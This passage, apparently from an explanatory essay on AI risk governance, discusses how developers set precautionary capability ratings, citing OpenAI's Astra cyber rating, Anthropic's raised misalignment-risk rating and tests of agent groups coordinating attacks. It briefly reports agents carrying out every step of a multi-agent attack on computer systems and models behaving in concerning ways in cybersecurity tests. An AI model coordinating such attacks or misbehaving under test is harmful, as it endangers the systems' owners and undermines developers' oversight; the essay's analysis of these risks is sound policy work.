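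The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. For a loss of $1 trillion, the required probability falls to about 0.002%, which no test of agents can distinguish from zero. The rule would then justify almost any precaution against almost any untested capability. It also ignores who bears the costs. A developer pays for monitoring, but its customers and strangers bear most of the losses from an attack, so a developer that considers only its own losses will tend to set its ratings too low. Caputo and colleagues note that AI companies currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, because regulators have not done so.

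### Ratings before tests exist

Developers have already raised ratings without conclusive evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, after internal tests of Astra and expert assessments, the company could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities".

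Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating and released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, given the right tools and access, can "find previously unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them". It can do so across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, as its *Path to Astra* had announced. In this case, the provisional rating was right and delayed the release by a few weeks. The case also shows that a model rated "Critical" under OpenAI's framework can still be released.

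Incidents can raise a risk rating even when nobody can calculate how often they happen. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

For Astra, OpenAI had a threshold and test results that came close to it. Most companies have neither for coordination, so a precautionary rating needs other support. Such a rating is easiest to defend when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, when someone can describe each step that leads to it, and when agents have already carried out some of those steps. The precaution should also be fairly easy to undo if it proves unnecessary.

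Attacks on computer systems by large groups of agents meet these conditions. The July agents carried out every step of such an attack, and a developer can isolate its test runs from one another at modest cost. A developer that has never tested groups therefore has good reason to assume, for now, that its strongest models can coordinate an attack. Price-fixing does not call for the same assumption, because its harm builds up gradually and a company can run a cheap pricing experiment before letting agents set prices. A swarm attack on a power grid would be severe enough, but agents have not yet demonstrated the steps specific to it, which is a reason to test those steps in isolation before choosing a level.

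A precautionary rating should also come with a description of the test that could remove it and a deadline for running that test. Otherwise a developer that ran careful tests and found no gain would get the same rating as one that ran none. For a group of agents, the test might compare 100 runs in which the agents share a forum with 100 in which they work separately on the same budget, with a deadline of three months. If the developer has not run the test by then, the rating should stay, because a missed deadline is not evidence that the agents are safe.
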